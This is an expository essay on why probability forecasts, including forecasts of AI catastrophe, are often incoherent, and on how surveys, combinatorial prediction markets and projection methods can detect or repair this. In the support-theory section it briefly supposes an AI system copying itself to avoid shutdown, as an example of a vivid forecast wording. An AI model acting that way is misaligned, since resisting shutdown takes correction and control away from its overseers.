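Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, offer a related model that suits one-off events better, because it lets people imagine cases as well as remember them. Someone who draws N cases and finds the event in S of them could answer S/N, but small samples make that too extreme. After one successful throw at a fairground coconut stall, she would put her chance of success at 100%. The model assumes that she also has a prior belief that probabilities of many sizes are possible. This has the same effect as adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures:

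answer = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

Suppose β is 1 and her single throw hits the coconut and knocks it off. She gives a probability of 2/3 to "hit", 2/3 to "hit and knocked off", and 1/3 to "hit but not knocked off". The last two should add up to the first, 2/3, but they add up to 1. She probably also draws a new sample for each question, which creates further contradictions.

For unconditional questions, the sampler and the noise model give the same average answers when d equals β / (N + 2β). They differ on conditional questions, where Zhu and colleagues report that the sampler predicted average judgments better in two experiments. But the difference can be small. If the licensing law forecaster applied the sampler's rule directly to imagined futures with and without the law, and d were again 0.05, her average gap would be 0.2 percentage points.

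Zhu and colleagues estimated β from how often British texts use phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely" and what probabilities people attach to them. The best fit was 0.27. With that value, a forecaster who imagines ten futures, none with an extinction, would answer 2.6%. She would need to imagine about 270 such futures to answer 0.1%. Forecasters who give such low numbers probably use another method, such as starting from the historical rate of similar disasters.

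### Descriptions that make a scenario seem likelier

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, explains incoherence through the wording of questions. *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability* (Zhao, Shah and Osherson, 2009) summarizes the theory as saying that the judged probability of an event depends on how much supporting evidence its description brings to mind. "An AI catastrophe by 2100" may bring little to mind. Adding "after a system copies itself to avoid shutdown" suggests a mechanism, so the longer description may seem more likely even though it covers fewer futures.

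The theory predicts that when a question spells out the parts of an event, the probabilities people give the parts will add up to more than the probability they give the whole. Zhao and colleagues found this with 557 people and 12 pairs of future events. In one pair, A was humans walking on Mars by 2050, and B was NASA merging with the European Space Agency by 2030. Different people judged each statement. Over the 12 pairs, they gave B an average probability of 46%, "A and B" 43%, and "not-A and B" 42%. The two parts total 85%, nearly twice the probability of B alone, and their total was higher than B's probability for every pair.

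Noise would also produce an excess, but not one this large. An average excess of 39 points implies a d of 0.39. At that level no average answer could be below 39%, but several were close to 20%. Either the descriptions inflated the answers or the amount of noise varied greatly between questions.

Costello and Watts object that support theory doesn't explain why the average probabilities people give an event and its opposite usually add up to 100%. They say Tversky and Koehler had to add a separate rule for this, while the noise model implies it. But the noise model doesn't predict some exceptions. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which one group of Italian students judged how likely it was that Milan's cathedral was taller than Notre Dame in Paris, and another group judged the reverse. The researchers told both groups that the heights differed, yet the average answers added up to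 only 72%.

Adding detail to a question doesn't always raise the forecast. *The samplr package* notes that people give lower probabilities when a question mentions unlikely examples than when it mentions likely ones. A condition that describes a far-fetched route to catastrophe might therefore lower the forecast.

If a vivid condition inflates P(A|B), the recomposed forecast will tend to be higher than the stated P(A), so the gap will be negative. This is a conjecture about AI questions, because the evidence for inflation comes mostly from "and" questions, and the experiments on conditional questions found much less of it.

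### Do people work out a conditional forecast from its parts?

Textbooks define P(A|B) as P(A and B) divided by P(B). To see whether people do this division in their heads, Zhao and colleagues showed 45 students sets of 20 colored shapes, too briefly for them to count the shapes. The students estimated, for example, the probability that a random shape was red, that it was a red square, and that it was a square, assuming it was red.

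| True P(A given B) | Direct answer | Computed from the students' other answers |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 35% | 70% |
| 67% | 63% | 93% |
| 89% | 82% | 103% |

The students' direct estimates of the probability of a square given red were close to the truth. The values computed by dividing their probability of "red square" by their probability of "red" were far too high, and one average exceeded 100%, which is impossible. Students overestimated "red square" and often underestimated "red", and both errors raise the computed value.

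A second experiment added a question about "not-A and B". Zhao and colleagues then replaced P(B) with the sum of its two parts, computing P(A|B) as P(A and B) / [P(A and B) + P(not-A and B)]. This gave 45%, 71% and 86%, compared with direct answers of 33%, 63% and 83%. It worked better than dividing by P(B) because the top and bottom of the fraction were both inflated.

For the 12 pairs of future events, the average direct answer was 45%. The textbook ratio gave 91%. The second ratio gave 50%, a result Zhao and colleagues call remarkably accurate. The match was looser for individual pairs, where the second ratio missed the direct answer by 8 points on average. Its largest misses, 18 and 20 points, were on the two outcomes with the lowest direct answers, and many AI catastrophe forecasts are much lower than those.

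People's answers for "A and B" were even closer to the direct P(A|B), differing by only 5 points on average. They should have been about half as high as P(A|B), because B was at 46%. Many people may have read "A and B" as "A, if B". This can't be checked, because no participant answered both questions about the same pair.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that people might judge a conditional probability by picturing a few scenarios in which B is true, often just one. If so, a forecaster could base P(A), P(A|B) and P(A|not-B) on three separate pictures of the future, and nothing would ensure that the three probabilities are consistent.

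### Misreading the question

Some misreadings would leave a recognizable pattern in a forecaster's numbers. The table shows how three mistakes would affect the conditional forecasts of someone who gives the licensing law a 30% chance and the accident a 17% chance.

| Mistake | If law | If no law | Recomposed | Gap | Range test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 17% | 0 | Passes |
| Gives P(A and B) for P(A given B) | 3% | 14% | 10.7% | +6.3 points | Fails |
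| Gives P(B given A) for P(A given B) | 17.6% | 82.4% | 62.9% | −45.9 points | Fails |
| Repeats P(A) for the "if no law" branch | 10% | 17% | 14.9% | +2.1 points | Just passes |

In the first mistake, the two conditional forecasts add up to P(A), so P(A) is higher than either. The Metaculus pair on computing restrictions fits this pattern a little. But the mistake can't explain the 15% forecast for restrictions if there is no human-machine parity. Forecasters gave parity a 96% chance, so the probability of "restrictions and no parity" could be at most 4%. Two of the experts who reviewed Carlsmith's premises may have made a similar error by ignoring the earlier steps in the chain.

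The second mistake is the inverse fallacy. Asked how likely an accident is if the law passes, the forecaster says how likely it is that the law passed if there was an accident. Her probabilities of an accident with and without the law then add up to 100%, which is an easy warning sign to check. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* attributes to this fallacy the fact that people's conditional probabilities for a hypothesis and its opposite often don't total 100%. In earlier data that the paper reanalyzes, the average total was 91.6%. But the students who judged colored shapes showed little sign of the fallacy. Their answers were closer to the correct conditional probability than to the reversed one, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

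The third mistake is neglecting the not-B branch. The forecaster thinks carefully about the law passing, but treats the world without it as the normal one and reuses her overall forecast there. The gap is P(B) × (1 − P(B)) × (P(A|not-B) − P(A|B)), where P(A|not-B) is the forecast she would have given with more thought. For given conditional forecasts, the gap is largest when P(B) is 50% and small when P(B) is near 0% or 100%. If her forecasts are 10% with the law and 20% without it, the gap is 2.1 points when the law is 30% likely and 0.9 points when it is 90% likely. Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that people picture a single scenario makes this mistake plausible, but their experiments didn't ask for P(A|not-B).

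### Conditions that signal how fast AI is advancing

A forecaster may also read "if the law passes" as "if we made the law pass". The answers differ when the law's passage would be evidence of something else, such as rapid AI progress.

Suppose 100 of 200 equally likely futures have fast AI progress and 100 have slow progress. The law passes in 50 of the fast futures and 10 of the slow ones. Accidents happen only in the fast futures, in 20% of those with the law and 30% of those without it. That makes 10 accidents in the 60 futures with the law and 15 in the 140 without it. The conditional forecasts are 16.7% with the law and 10.7% without it, and the unconditional forecast, P(A), is 12.5%. The accident rate is higher in futures with the law because the law mostly passes when AI is advancing quickly.

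If the law were imposed in all 200 futures, there would be 20 accidents (10%), and if it were blocked in all of them, there would be 30 (15%). If the forecaster gives these numbers as her conditional forecasts, the recomposed forecast is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.15, or 13.5%. The gap is only −1 point and she passes the range test, but her conditional difference is −5 points instead of +6. A forecaster can easily pass a coherence check despite a misreading that reverses the apparent effect of the law.

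Wording might encourage this mistake. Zhao and colleagues discuss "would" sentences, such as "People would reach Mars by 2050 if the two space agencies merged." Philosophers have shown that no rule for combining A and B into a single sentence can always give that sentence the probability P(A|B). It is still conjecture that forecasters confuse the two questions on AI topics.

### Distant dates and vague conditions

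Distant deadlines could make incoherence worse. Possible futures differ more from each other over longer periods, so the few that a forecaster imagines for one question may have little in common with those she imagines for the next. But a longer deadline also gives an outcome more time to happen, and the same amount of noise matters less when a tiny probability rises. Zhao and colleagues' Mars question had a 2050 deadline, but they didn't compare near and distant deadlines, so either effect could be larger.

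A forecaster's numbers could also fail to add up because the condition is vague. She might take "significant AI regulation" to mean a licensing law when she estimates P(B) and a weak disclosure rule when she estimates P(A|B). Her estimates would then be about different events, and reasoning more carefully about each one wouldn't make them agree.

The closest test of vagueness used language models and had mixed results. When Potash replaced the probabilities in a fault-diagnosis puzzle with words such as "usually", six of the seven models still had average residuals of only 0.04 to 0.11 in log-odds. Gemini's was 0.075, a small fraction of its residual on the puzzles that also linked several uncertain claims, so vague wording alone seems to cause less incoherence.

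## Can the way forecasts are collected prevent the contradiction?

Researchers can design a survey or a market in which the law of total probability always holds. Doing so moves the errors that caused the contradiction into another number rather than removing them. No published experiment appears to have compared the accuracy of the possible survey designs.

### Four ways to ask

Survey designers can ask for three of the four probabilities and compute the last one, or ask for all four, show forecasters any inconsistency and request a revision. They can also ask for the probability of each of the four combinations of A and B (a joint table), or ask how many times more or less likely A would be if B happened. The table applies these designs to the licensing law forecaster who originally gave P(A) = 25%, P(B) = 30%, P(A|B) = 10% and P(A|not-B) = 20%.

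| Design | Her answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three numbers, P(A given not-B) computed | 25%, 30%, 10% | Risk without the law is 31.4% |
| Three numbers, P(A) computed | 30%, 10%, 20% | Overall risk is 17% |
| All four numbers | 25%, 30%, 10%, 20% | She sees a gap of 8 points |
| Joint table, if she follows her conditional forecasts | 3%, 14%, 27%, 56% | Overall risk is 17% |
| Relative change | 25%, 30%, "0.4 times as likely with the law" | Risk without the law is 31.4% |

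Computing a conditional forecast can magnify errors. Computing P(A|not-B) means dividing by P(not-B), which is 0.70 here, so a one-point error in P(A) becomes 1.4 points. Computing P(A|B) means dividing by P(B), which is 0.30, so the same error becomes 3.3 points. If the law had only a 5% chance of passing, that error would become 20 points. Computing P(A) is safer because the result is a weighted average of the two conditional forecasts, and a ten-point error in P(B) shifts it by only one point. But the researcher then has no direct forecast of P(A) to compare with the result. The choice of which forecast to compute also affects how much the law appears to reduce the risk.

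Of these designs, only asking for all four numbers reveals the contradiction. It works best if the researcher keeps the original answers, because a revision can remove the gap without improving any forecast. For example, a forecaster who is shown that her other answers imply 17% may just type 17%.

Molly treats such a gap as a sign that the event matters and prefers to leave it in place. Her formula for how informative an event is uses all four numbers and doesn't force them to agree. This mixes up how useful it is to think about an event with how useful it is to learn whether it happened. Suppose a forecaster starts with a P(A) of 10%, thinks about B, and decides that the probability of A is 13% whether or not B happens. The formula gives B a positive score, although learning whether B happened would tell the forecaster nothing about A.

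A joint table is coherent if its entries are non-negative and add up to 100%. The forecaster never states a conditional probability, so she can't state one that conflicts with the rest. However, her answers may depend on how the researcher divides up the possibilities. *Partition-Dependent Framing Effects in Lab and Field Prediction Markets*, by Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, reports this effect even among traders with money at stake, in a laboratory study, in basketball and football betting, and in trading on economic statistics.

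This is a bigger concern with large tables. Four yes-or-no warning signs have 16 combinations, and in only one of them does no warning sign happen. Suppose a forecaster gives that combination a 60% chance, but the layout pulls each of her answers a tenth of the way towards an equal split. Her table would still be coherent, but she would enter 54.6% instead of 60%, and the chance of at least one warning sign would rise from 40% to 45.4%.

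Asking for a relative change suits rare outcomes. A forecaster may be confident that a warning sign would triple the risk without knowing whether the risk is 0.1% or 1%. If r is the multiplier when B happens and s is the multiplier when it doesn't, then:

P(B) × r + P(not-B) × s = 1

P(A) cancels out, so the researcher can check the multipliers whatever the overall risk is. If the sign has a 20% chance of appearing and would triple the risk, its absence must halve the risk. A forecaster who gives those two numbers but says the sign's absence would change nothing has contradicted herself. A survey that asks for only one multiplier is equivalent to one that asks for three numbers and computes the fourth.

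The closest evidence on accuracy comes from Zhao and colleagues' experiment with colored shapes, in which students' direct conditional estimates were more accurate than those computed from their "and" answers. This is only weak evidence against joint tables, because the students answered each part separately and their answers didn't have to add up to 100%.

### The method of *Conditional Trees*

McCaslin and colleagues used more than one of these designs in their study of extinction risk from AI. In 24 interviews, they asked for P(U), the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and for P(U|C), where C is an event that would change that probability, but their script left out P(C). In their notes on the method, they say they should have asked for it. Without P(C), almost any two answers are compatible. The interviewers did ask for events with at least a 10% chance of happening,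 so a coherent P(U|C) for the first event in each interview could be at most ten times P(U).

The researchers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and later about 20 minutes on each of 13 selected questions. The study's summary describes forecasts of how beliefs would change after either a yes or a no answer, but the methods section lists only P(U), P(C) and P(U|C). The formula for how informative a question is also requires P(U|not-C), which the researchers must have calculated from the other three.

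One forecaster's answers show the effect of computing that number. The forecaster gave a 0.5% chance that, by 2030, AI systems would be preventing many people from doing things such as voting, traveling or using their money, and said this would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Those answers imply a risk of 0.05% if it doesn't happen, so an outcome the forecaster was 99.5% sure of would halve the risk. If the survey had asked for that risk directly, the forecaster might well have said it would stay at 0.1%, which would be consistent only with a P(U) of about 0.15%.

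McCaslin and colleagues report that the question scored 25% of the maximum for this forecaster. The computed risk of 0.05% gives 25.1%, while an answer of 0.1% would have given 23.2%, which confirms that the researchers computed the missing number. The choice between the two numbers barely changed the score here. This forecaster's opinion mattered much more, because it accounted for almost nine tenths of the group's total score on the question, which ranked first among those with a 2030 deadline.

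The survey prompted forecasters to revise impossible answers, but it may have limited which answers they could change. According to a footnote, they could not revise "this forecast" later. That phrase may refer to their own P(U) or only to their guess at the experts' P(U). If it refers to their own P(U), they could fix a contradiction only by changing P(C) or P(U|C). They could also review their answers at the end of each part, although a coding error forced some to do so outside the survey.

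Seven of the eight superforecasters later each filled in a table of the 16 possible combinations of four events, giving the probability of each combination and the risk of extinction if it happened. The researchers made sure that each person's probabilities added up to 100%, and showed them the P(U) that their answers implied. The task was too laborious, so the researchers did not give it to the experts.

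Two of the seven forecasters now gave a much higher P(U) than in the main survey. One raised it from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, while the remaining five didn't change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues say the increases may have come from thinking through the combinations or from events between the main survey in July 2023 and the start of this one in February 2024. A comparison group that gave a new P(U) without filling in the table would have helped separate the two explanations.

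The group's result is probably another case where each person's forecasts are coherent but the averages are inconsistent. In the main survey, the eight forecasters' average P(U) was 0.25%, which totals about 2 percentage points. The two increases add 3.5 points, so the new average for seven people is at most about 0.8%, but the published diagram starts from 0.94%. The researchers probably averaged the probabilities of the combinations and the conditional risks separately, then multiplied the averages. They could have avoided the discrepancy by averaging each person's probability of "this combination and extinction".

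The average multipliers have a similar problem. For the question about AI restricting people's lives, the superforecasters' average P(C) was 16% and their average multiplier was 13.4. No single person could hold both views, because the product can't exceed 1 and 0.16 × 13.4 is more than 2. The averages combine one person who gave a tiny P(C) and a multiplier of 100 with seven who gave higher probabilities and multipliers that averaged about 1.

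### One market for all the numbers

Prediction markets can also prevent contradictions by calculating every price from one joint table. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a way to do this with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade. A trader changes one of the probabilities, and the program updates the table. When the outcome is known, she gains or loses an amount that depends on how her trade changed the probability of what happened:

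gain = b × ln(new probability / old probability)

The constant b sets the size of the stakes. In the licensing law example, suppose the table starts with the coherent probabilities above and b is 100 points. A trader thinks the law would be less effective than the current probability implies, so she raises P(A|B) from 0.10 to 0.15.

| Outcome | Before | After | Trader's gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
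| Law, accident | 3% | 4.5% | +40.5 |
| Law, no accident | 27% | 25.5% | −5.7 |
| No law, accident | 14% | 14% | 0 |
| No law, no accident | 56% | 56% | 0 |

The trade is a called-off bet, because she neither gains nor loses anything if there is no law. It leaves the law's probability at 30% and the risk without the law at 20%, but it raises P(A) from 0.17 to 0.185, even if nobody notices that the two forecasts are connected.

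Hanson proved that a bet on A given B leaves P(B) unchanged under this rule, and that no other scoring rule has this property when there are at least three possible outcomes. If the market used a quadratic rule like the Brier score, the same called-off bet would push the law's probability from 30% to about 30.9%, even though the trader had expressed no opinion about the law's chances.

The shared table turns a contradiction into a dispute between traders. Suppose another trader thinks the overall risk was right at 17% and moves it back. The program scales down the probabilities of both outcomes with an accident and scales up the other two. The risk with the law falls to 13.7%, the risk without it falls to 18.4%, and the law's probability rises slightly to 30.1%. This second trade partly reverses the first, and the more confident trader can bet again. On a website with separate questions,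 the two opinions could have remained side by side indefinitely.

The sponsor covers the market maker's losses. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, the market maker can lose at most b × ln 4, or about 139 points. Two separate yes-or-no markets with the same b have the same maximum combined loss, so including the conditional forecasts doesn't increase it.

*An Experimental Test of Combinatorial Information Markets* compared combinatorial markets in the laboratory with simple markets and with individuals working alone, using groups of three people with three variables and groups of six with eight. Hanson (2008), who invented the method, says in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that laboratory experiments confirmed the markets were feasible and accurate. These experiments don't show which survey design works best for one person.

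### DAGGRE and SciCast

Researchers at George Mason University built two public markets with funding from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. DAGGRE ran from September 2011 to May 2013 and covered world events. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013) reports that it had about 100 questions at a time and 300 users a month. DAGGRE paid its users, but not for accuracy.

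DAGGRE began with separate questions, and the team used one of them to test recomposition. In *Improving Forecasting Accuracy Using Bayesian Network Decomposition in Prediction Markets*, Berea, Maxwell and Twardy (2012) studied whether Greece would leave the European Union by June 2012. They built a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events with a conditional probability for each link. Greece could withdraw or be expelled, and expulsion required Germany and all the other members to vote for it. The market supplied probabilities for withdrawal and for Germany's vote, and the researchers supplied the links, including a 90% chance that the other members would follow Germany.

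Greece stayed, and the recomposed forecast had a better Brier score than the market's direct forecast, 0.000032 against 0.002455. Part of the difference came from a rule that stopped traders from forecasting below 1%. With the same limit, the network's score was 0.000124, still about a twentieth of the market's. But this was one question, and the market had already put the probability below 10% when the comparison began. Since the answer was no, any method that lowered the forecast would have improved the score.

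Berea and colleagues then tried a new question about Greece with a 2013 deadline, and the network's forecasts again differed from the market's. They suggested that the model might be wrong, that traders might be neglecting the supporting questions, or that traders' beliefs might be incoherent. A gap between a market and a network isn't enough to show which explanation is correct.

SciCast, the successor to DAGGRE, covered science and technology. *Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets* (Twardy, 2018) reports that about 10,000 participants entered 130,000 probabilities over 540 days. Across 619 completed questions, the average error was 0.3, on a scale where 0 is perfect and a coin toss scores 0.5. IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Forecasts of Significant Science and Technology Events* reports that SciCast improved on accuracy benchmarks by up to 40%. These results suggest that the forecasts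 were useful, but measuring how much of the accuracy came from linking the questions would require comparison with a similar crowd answering the same questions without links.

SciCast also had trouble keeping people active. Most users played for points. Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (*SciCast*, 2015) found that small payments for activity produced large bursts of forecasting, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. By 2018, the market had closed and only a demonstration site remained.

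### The computational limit

A full joint table doubles in size with each added yes-or-no question. Two questions need four entries, 20 need about a million, and 100 need more than 10³⁰. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) puts the practical limit for a full table at about 20 related questions. No known method calculates market prices quickly in every case.

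DAGGRE and SciCast avoided this by using Bayesian networks, which store only the links between related questions and assume that other questions are independent once those links are known. The difficulty then depends on how tangled the network is, as measured by its "treewidth", which is roughly the number of questions one would have to merge to turn the network into a branching tree. Overcoming Bias' *We Can Do Low-Treewidth Combinatorial Prediction Markets!*, a post about DAGGRE, reports that an ordinary laptop could handle a network of a thousand questions with a treewidth of ten in a fraction of a second.

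This method prevents traders from entering some conditional forecasts. DAGGRE accepted a forecast of A given B only if both questions belonged to the same closely linked group. If the licensing law and the accident had no connection in the network, the market would show the same probability of an accident with or without the law. Those probabilities would pass every coherence test, but they would be equal because of the network's structure rather than anyone's opinion.

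*Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016) instead uses software for solving large optimization problems to remove inconsistencies between prices, and reports better accuracy on real betting data. The worst cases remain intractable, so the method relies on typical cases being easier. Approximate prices also carry a financial risk. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, warns that errors in calculating probabilities could turn a market maker into a "money pump" that traders could repeatedly exploit for profit.

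A website can still run a coherent market on one AI outcome and one condition, because the table of their joint probabilities has only four entries. The limit matters for a market that tries to link hundreds of AI questions.

### Why separate markets stay inconsistent

When each question has its own market, coherence depends on traders noticing inconsistent prices and finding them worth correcting. The bettor who traded against the licensing law forecaster could guarantee a profit of 0.08. To earn that profit from the same prices in four separate markets, he would have to tie up 1.12. Selling the bet on an accident at 0.25 would require a deposit of 0.75 to cover a possible payout of 1. The two called-off bets would cost 0.10 and 0.20, and his small bet against the law would require another 0.07.

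If the accident question takes four years to resolve, he earns about 2% a year, even allowing for the money he gets back when the law's fate is known. A savings account would probably pay more. A 2% fee on his stake would take more than a quarter of his profit, or all of it if the gap were two points instead of eight.

The deposits are so large because the markets don't account for the way his bets offset each other. He can't lose overall, so a market that calculated his deposit from all his trades together could require no deposit. Sun and colleagues give the simpler example of someone who owns one asset that pays $10 if A happens and another that pays $10 if it doesn't. Together they are worth exactly $10, but a basic system holds the money until A resolves. Laskey and colleagues point out that a basic system also reserves enough to cover losses on both of two paired called-off bets, even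 though only one can count. DAGGRE and SciCast calculated each user's worst possible result across all their trades, so that users could reuse money that a basic system would have held.

Thin trading reduces the reward further. If other traders will buy or sell only 50 one-dollar contracts at the quoted prices, the total profit is $4. To earn it, the bettor must read four sets of rules and check that "serious AI accident" means the same thing in each. If one market counts an incident that another excludes, the guaranteed profit could become a loss. Conditional markets on unlikely events are especially unattractive, because if the event has a 2% chance of happening, a trader has a 98% chance of getting the money back with no profit.

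Traders have more reason to look for inconsistent forecasts when they bet real money, because play money removes most of the reward for finding them. But they also have more reason to avoid markets that will probably refund them, since waiting for a refund has a financial cost when the money is real.

Markets on extinction have a problem besides the long wait, because someone who correctly bets that AI will cause human extinction can't collect her winnings. Traders therefore have a reason to sell at almost any price above zero, which pushes P(A), P(A|B) and P(A|not-B) down together. The resulting prices could be coherent and still far below the probabilities traders believe are right.

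## Can adjusting forecasts afterwards repair them?

Adjusting forecasts afterwards can always make them coherent, and the right kind of adjustment is guaranteed to improve their combined score, though the guaranteed improvement is usually tiny. Different adjustments can make the same forecasts coherent, so one valid repair can make a law look protective while another makes it look dangerous. In a 2026 test on language models, reading the reasoning behind the forecasts improved accuracy far more than making the forecasts coherent.

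### Projection and its guarantee

Projection replaces incoherent forecasts with the nearest coherent ones. It is simplest for forecasts without conditions, so the licensing law forecaster's conditional forecasts must first be converted into "and" forecasts: 3% for "law and accident" and 14% for "no law and accident". These should add up to her overall forecast of 25%, but they total 17%.

Projection divides the 8-point gap equally among the three forecasts. It lowers the overall forecast by 2.67 points, to 22.3%, and raises the other two by the same amount, to 5.7% and 16.7%. The table shows the sum of the three forecasts' Brier scores for each possible outcome.

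| Outcome | Original total | Total after projection | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 0.0830 | 0.0809 | 0.0021 |
| Law and accident | 1.5230 | 1.5209 | 0.0021 |
| No law and accident | 1.3030 | 1.3009 | 0.0021 |

Geometry explains why the improvement is always the same. The three forecasts are the coordinates of a point in space. Coherent forecasts lie on a flat surface where the first coordinate equals the sum of the other two, and so does every possible outcome. An accident with the law, for example, is the point (1, 1, 0). The total Brier score is the squared distance between the forecasts and the outcome. The shortest route from the original forecasts to the surface meets it at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem:

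(original to outcome)² = (projected to outcome)² + (original to projected)²

The last term is 0.0021 whatever the outcome. For three forecasts like these, it equals a third of the squared gap, so a one-point gap guarantees an improvement of only 0.00003. Many forecasts of AI catastrophe are too low to produce a gap much larger than one point.

The guarantee also covers only the total score. If there is no accident, which is the most likely outcome, the overall forecast scores better, but both "and" forecasts score worse because projection raised them.

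De Finetti proved the result for the Brier score. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extended it to every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 if she says 60% and 0.2425 if she says 65%. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, saying 65% would lower her expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, so that rule isn't proper.

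Predd and colleagues showed that, under any rule of this kind, every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative that scores better in every possible outcome, and no coherent set has such an alternative. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, proved that the result holds under a condition weaker than continuity.

Each scoring rule has its own measure of distance, so the "nearest" coherent forecasts depend on the rule. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Projection under that rule gives about 21%, 4% and 17%. It moves the 3% forecast much less than Brier projection does, because the logarithmic score is more sensitive to small changes in small probabilities.

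### Why conditional forecasts are harder

Surveys and forecasting websites usually ask for P(A|B) directly instead of "A and B", and simple projection then loses its guarantee. The law of total probability multiplies P(B) by P(A|B), and the analyst can now adjust both. The coherent forecasts therefore form a curved surface instead of a flat one, so the argument from Pythagoras's theorem fails. Scoring also differs, because a conditional forecast is scored only if its condition comes true.

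Suppose an analyst ignores both problems and moves the forecaster's four original numbers to the nearest coherent set. P(A) falls to 20.0% and P(B) to 29.4%, while the conditional forecasts rise to 11.5% with the law and 23.5% without it. The total Brier score improves by about 0.011 if there is no accident, but it gets worse by 0.060 if an accident happens with the law and by 0.019 if one happens without it.

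De Finetti's criterion, as Schervish and colleagues state it, covers conditional forecasts too. A rival set of forecasts that scores better in every outcome therefore still exists, but it is difficult to find.

*Conditional random quantities and compounds of conditionals* (Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2013) treats a conditional forecast of p as a called-off bet that pays 1 or 0 if the condition holds and returns the price, p, if it fails. Because p is one of the possible payments, the corners of the coherent region depend on the forecaster's own numbers. Projecting the forecasts onto this region changes those numbers, which moves the region, so the new forecasts may still be incoherent.

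In the licensing law example, projecting onto this region once cuts the gap from 8 points to 2.7. The analyst can then recalculate the region and project again. Each round cuts the gap to about a third of its previous size and improves the total score in all four outcomes. The forecasts settle at about 21% overall, 14% with the law and 24% without it, for a total improvement of about 0.003. These final forecasts are almost exactly the rival forecasts that beat her original ones in de Finetti's argument.

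### The choice of repair can reverse the law's apparent effect

All the repairs in the table are coherent. They keep P(B) at 30%, except that the repeated projection lowers it to 29.6%.

| Repair | P(A) | P(A given B) | P(A given not-B) | Conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original forecasts) | 25% | 10% | 20% | −10 points |
| Project the "and" forecasts, Brier score | 22.3% | 18.9% | 23.8% | −5 points |
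| Project the "and" forecasts, logarithmic score | 20.8% | 12.6% | 24.4% | −12 points |
| Project the conditional forecasts repeatedly | 21% | 14% | 24% | −10 points |
| Reset P(A) | 17% | 10% | 20% | −10 points |
| Recompute P(A given not-B) | 25% | 10% | 31.4% | −21 points |
| Recompute P(A given B) | 25% | 36.7% | 20% | +17 points |

An analyst who picks a repair for convenience is therefore also picking a conclusion about the law.

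The Brier projection of the "and" forecasts halves the conditional difference because it adds the same 2.67 points to each forecast, and these are then divided by different probabilities. Dividing by P(B), which is 0.30, adds 8.9 points to the risk with the law, while dividing by P(not B), which is 0.70, adds only 3.8 points to the risk without it. The halving is therefore not based on any information about laws or accidents.

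The distortion grows as the condition becomes less likely. If the forecaster had given the law a 5% chance and kept her other answers, the same method would raise her forecast of an accident with the law from 10% to 47%. That would be more than double the risk without the law, although she thinks the law would halve it.

Projection gives an even stranger result for the Metaculus pair on computing restrictions. Forecasters there gave human-machine parity a 96% chance. They gave restrictions a 30% chance with parity, 15% without it and 39.9% overall. Projecting the forecasts for parity, restrictions, "restrictions and parity" and "restrictions and no parity" together makes restrictions 34% likely with parity and 100% likely without it. The second figure is so high because projection adds 3.5 points to the 0.6% chance of "restrictions and no parity", which brings it up to the entire 4% chance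 of no parity. The repaired forecasts are coherent, but possibly no forecaster on the site believed anything like them.

An analyst who knows which forecasts are reliable can do better by giving them more weight, so that projection moves them less. Resetting P(A) to 17% is the extreme case, in which she trusts every number except P(A). If she doesn't know which forecasts are reliable, projection can make an accurate one worse.

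*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* illustrates this with an invented example, in which the forecasts are 40% that a candidate wins by at least 1% and 50% that the candidate wins by at least 5%. Projection sets both forecasts to 45%. If the correct probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and projection makes it wrong. The total squared distance from the correct probabilities still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, but someone who needed only the first forecast is worse off.

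### Combining and weighting many people's forecasts

Projection can also combine forecasts from a group. The blog post *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) describes the coherent approximation principle, a method that Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi introduced in 2006. The method takes a group's forecasts, some of which may be incoherent, and looks for the single coherent set closest to them. If everyone answers every question and the analyst measures closeness by squared differences, this is the same as averaging the answers to each question and then projecting the averages.

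People often skip questions, however. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2008) presents a method for combining forecasts from people who are incoherent and answer different questions. AI forecasts have the same problem, since the people who answer a conditional pair on Metaculus may not answer its parent or child question. In experiments on real-world forecasts, Predd and colleagues report "competitive forecasting gains" over rival ways of combining judgments. Those experiments compare methods for combining a group's forecasts, so they don't show how much coherence would improve one person's forecasts.

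Weights can also make some people count more than others. Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, argue for giving more weight to more credible judges, but it is hard to know who is credible before the outcomes are known. Karvetski and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, ask every forecaster several related questions and base the weights partly on how incoherent each person's answers are.

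Suppose one forecaster gives an AI accident a 10% chance, and her other answers imply the same figure. Another says 30%, but his other answers imply 10%. The unweighted average of their forecasts is 20%. If the analyst gives the coherent forecaster three times as much weight, the average falls to 15%. Unlike projection, this weighting changes the group's forecast without changing any individual's answers.

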